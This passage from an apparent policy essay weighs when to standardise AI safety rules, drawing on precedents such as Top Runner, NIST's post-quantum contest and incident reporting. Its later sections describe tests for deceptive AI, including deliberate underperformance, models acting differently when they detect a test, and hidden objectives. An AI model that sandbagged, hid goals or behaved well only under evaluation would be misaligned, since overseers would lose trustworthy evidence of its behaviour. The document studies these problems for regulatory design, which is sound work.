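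The average efficiency of room air conditioners rose by about 68 percent between 1997 and 2004, slightly above the official forecast of 66 percent. Refrigerators improved by about 55 percent between 1998 and 2004, against a forecast of about 31 percent. It is unclear how much of this improvement the programme caused, because electricity was expensive in Japan and companies were already competing on efficiency. The refrigerator target may also have been too easy.

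The approach removes most of the doubt about whether a target is achievable, because a company already sells a product near that level. It codifies the leader's practice but gives everyone else time to catch up. In the earlier example, a regulator could require all five developers to reach the leader's 30 days of outside testing by 2029.

A standard that bases its target on the leaders' performance needs a measure that everyone accepts and that is hard to fake. Electricity use is such a measure, and the share of planted harmful actions that a developer's monitor catches might become one if outsiders planted them. An overall safety score would not work because developers disagree on how to calculate it. Some leading developers might also hold back to avoid raising the target. Japanese manufacturers facing such a target had a reason to keep improving, because efficient refrigerators save buyers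 money, but few customers pay extra for an AI model that outsiders have tested for longer.

### Open trials before adoption

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. In December 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers anywhere to propose replacements. It received 82 proposals by the November 2017 deadline, accepted 69 as complete, and published those 69 so anyone could try to break them.

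Some candidates survived for years before failing. Rainbow, a digital signature method, was one of seven finalists when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed in February 2022 that a laptop could break its lowest security level in a weekend. In July NIST chose its first four methods and kept SIKE under consideration. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken a version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Specialists had been studying the idea behind SIKE since 2011.

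If NIST had standardised either method in 2018, governments and companies might have spent years installing encryption that a laptop could defeat. The trial saved them from a large *R*, but it was slow, and NIST did not publish the first three standards until August 2024. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a quantum computer, so every year of the trial left some secrets exposed.

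The contest worked well because anyone who broke a method could prove it and became well known for doing so. Surviving the contest did not prove that a method was secure, because someone could still break it later. NIST therefore selected methods that depend on different kinds of mathematics. Collingridge similarly advised keeping several options open, so that society does not rely on any one technology.

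### Duties that wait for a threshold

A legislature can write a duty now that applies only when a model reaches a stated, dangerous level of ability. If models are three years from that level and studies of the required safeguard take two, the regulator will know whether the safeguard works before any developer has to pay for it. The regulator can cancel or replace a mistaken duty before it takes effect. Developers also get three years' notice, which they would lose if the legislature waited for a dangerous model before writing the duty.

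The timing depends on recognising when a model has reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections its policy required above a certain level of biological danger. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was above that level, though it had not confirmed that it was. The threshold had an effect because the company treated this uncertainty as a reason to act.

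A law would have to assign the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, inconclusive tests will keep delaying the duty. Requiring the developer to prove that a model is below the threshold will bring the duty into force early when tests are inconclusive, sometimes for models that do not need it. The second rule fits better when the harm would be severe and the safeguard is affordable.

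A threshold based on the computing power used in training avoids this argument because it is much easier to check. But developers can make a model more capable without using more computing power, so the duty may start too late. The duty will also cover some harmless models.

### Review dates and zero drafts

A process requirement can stay useful after the methods change, especially if someone must review it by a fixed date. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. From 2027, a state department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers.

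A review date doesn't guarantee a revision, because the legislature can ignore the recommendation. An expiry date is stronger. If the standard in the example lapsed after two years unless the regulator renewed it, a mistake could not last three years by neglect, and the break-even chance would fall from 0.48 to 0.38. But a useful standard can lapse too, perhaps because a legislature is deadlocked on something else. Expiry therefore suits a detailed method, such as a particular benchmark, better than a basic duty to test.

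Slow drafting lengthens the wait for a standard. If a committee begins work only after the two years of studies and then takes another two, *T* is four years. The break-even chance with *R* = 3 falls to 0.32, so the regulator has more reason to act before the studies finish. Drafting during the studies would keep the wait at two years.

NIST's "zero drafts" could help with this. NIST gathers comments from anyone interested, writes as complete a text as it can, and hands it to a standards body, whose committee can change it. It began a pilot in 2025 on topics including how to document models and data and how to test AI systems. A zero draft is not itself binding, so a mistake in one is easy to correct. Roberts and Ziosi describe the aims as speed and broader participation, and suggest that standards bodies could gradually make these drafts a larger part of their procedures.

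Some civil society experts interviewed about such schemes were sceptical, and said that anything short of full participation would not give them real influence. The concern is reasonable, since a committee under pressure may keep most of a draft that looks finished. A zero draft also cannot show that a practice works, so it is most useful for practices that people already have good reason to adopt but describe in different ways.

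### Two AI practices compared

Incident reporting and tests for deceptive behaviour show how far the answers can differ. The values below are guesses on an arbitrary scale, chosen to show the reasoning. The last two rows distinguish between requiring developers to run deception tests and report the results, and requiring a model to pass such a test before release.

| Requirement | *h* | *c* | *d* | *T* | *R* | Break-even *p* |
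|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Run deception tests and report the results | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Pass a deception test before release | 20 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.63 |

The pass mark would avert the most harm if it worked, but it also needs the most confidence before it is standardised. Its *d* and *R* are high because a bad test would reassure people about a dangerous model, and they might not discover the mistake for years.

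### Incident reporting

Waiting to standardise incident reporting would produce little evidence, because the evidence comes from the reports themselves. Trout and colleagues argue that each report is valuable because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a fault that one customer discovers may affect thousands of others.

Mistakes in a reporting rule are also fairly easy to see. If the definition is too broad, the regulator will receive many trivial reports in the first year. If it is too narrow, journalists or victims will reveal incidents that nobody had to report. The regulator can then change the form without asking developers to rebuild anything.

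Few reported AI incidents have led to any visible response, so a sceptic might put the chance that a reporting duty works at 0.4. That is still above the break-even chance of 0.31. Someone who put the chance of success at 0.2 should prefer to wait or, better, insist that the law also fund staff to read the reports.

The recombinant DNA approach fits this case. A regulator could begin by requiring a report of every unauthorised break-in by an AI system, however harmless. If most reports concerned the same harmless error, the regulator could exempt it, much as NIH exempted the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. A zero draft could provide a common reporting form, so developers would not have to describe the same incident differently in California, New York and Brussels.

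The main danger is that developers would look less hard for incidents they would have to report. Trout and colleagues recommend two reporting channels, which would reduce this problem. Developers would have to disclose severe incidents, as companies listed on American stock markets must disclose serious cyber incidents. NIST would also run a separate database of voluntary, anonymous reports, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Pilots and other aviation workers have reported mistakes and near misses to NASA since 1976, and they trust the system partly because NASA does not regulate them.

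### Tests for deceptive behaviour

A test for deceptive behaviour puts a model in a situation where it could achieve a goal, whether its own or one set by its instructions, by misleading people. For example, testers might give a model information that a high score will lead its developer to restrict it, then check whether it deliberately answers badly. The main difficulty is distinguishing a model that would not deceive anyone from one that has detected the test.

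In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests for deception, reported on an attempt to train this behaviour away. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model took hidden actions against its instructions in 0.4 percent of test cases, down from 13 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness made the models behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

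From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran, so the cars kept passing. American regulators announced the deception in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust on the road. *R* was therefore about six years, even though instruments can measure the pollutant directly. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

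A required pass mark would make this more likely. A developer whose model failed would train it until it passed. That training could teach the model either to be honest or to recognise the test, and the score would be the same in both cases.

The possibility that deceptive AI could be catastrophic is a strong reason to fund better tests quickly, but a much weaker reason to rely on the present ones. Doubling *h* to 40 to reflect a greater danger lowers the break-even chance from 0.63 to 0.44. But false reassurance is also more harmful when the danger is greater, and if *d* doubles to 20 as well, the break-even chance falls only to 0.59.

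Requiring developers to run the tests and report the results is easier to justify now. Regulators would learn how different models behave, and a low score alone would not permit a release. Developers should report detailed results to the regulator rather than through a public ranking, which would bring back much of the pressure to train for the test. They should also keep some test situations out of training.

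Most of the other designs are poorly suited to a pass mark. Under a Top Runner rule, the developer whose model was best at hiding its behaviour could set the target for everyone. A capability threshold has a similar problem, because a model that can deceive its testers might also hide that it is above the threshold.

An open trial is more promising, because researchers can create cases where they know the right answer. Anthropic ran a small one in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, could not inspect the model's internal workings or its training data. Because the trial used only one model and a planted objective, it is better evidence that such contests are possible than that the methods are reliable.

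NIST or one of the government AI institutes could run the same contest on a larger scale. One group would prepare a set of models, some deceptive and some not, and rival teams would try to tell them apart. Other researchers would meanwhile try to train models that fool the leading methods. A method that kept working against these attacks, and gave independent teams the same answers, would be a reasonable basis for a pass mark. The organisers would have to repeat the contest with each new generation of models, and the pass mark should expire if the method stops working.
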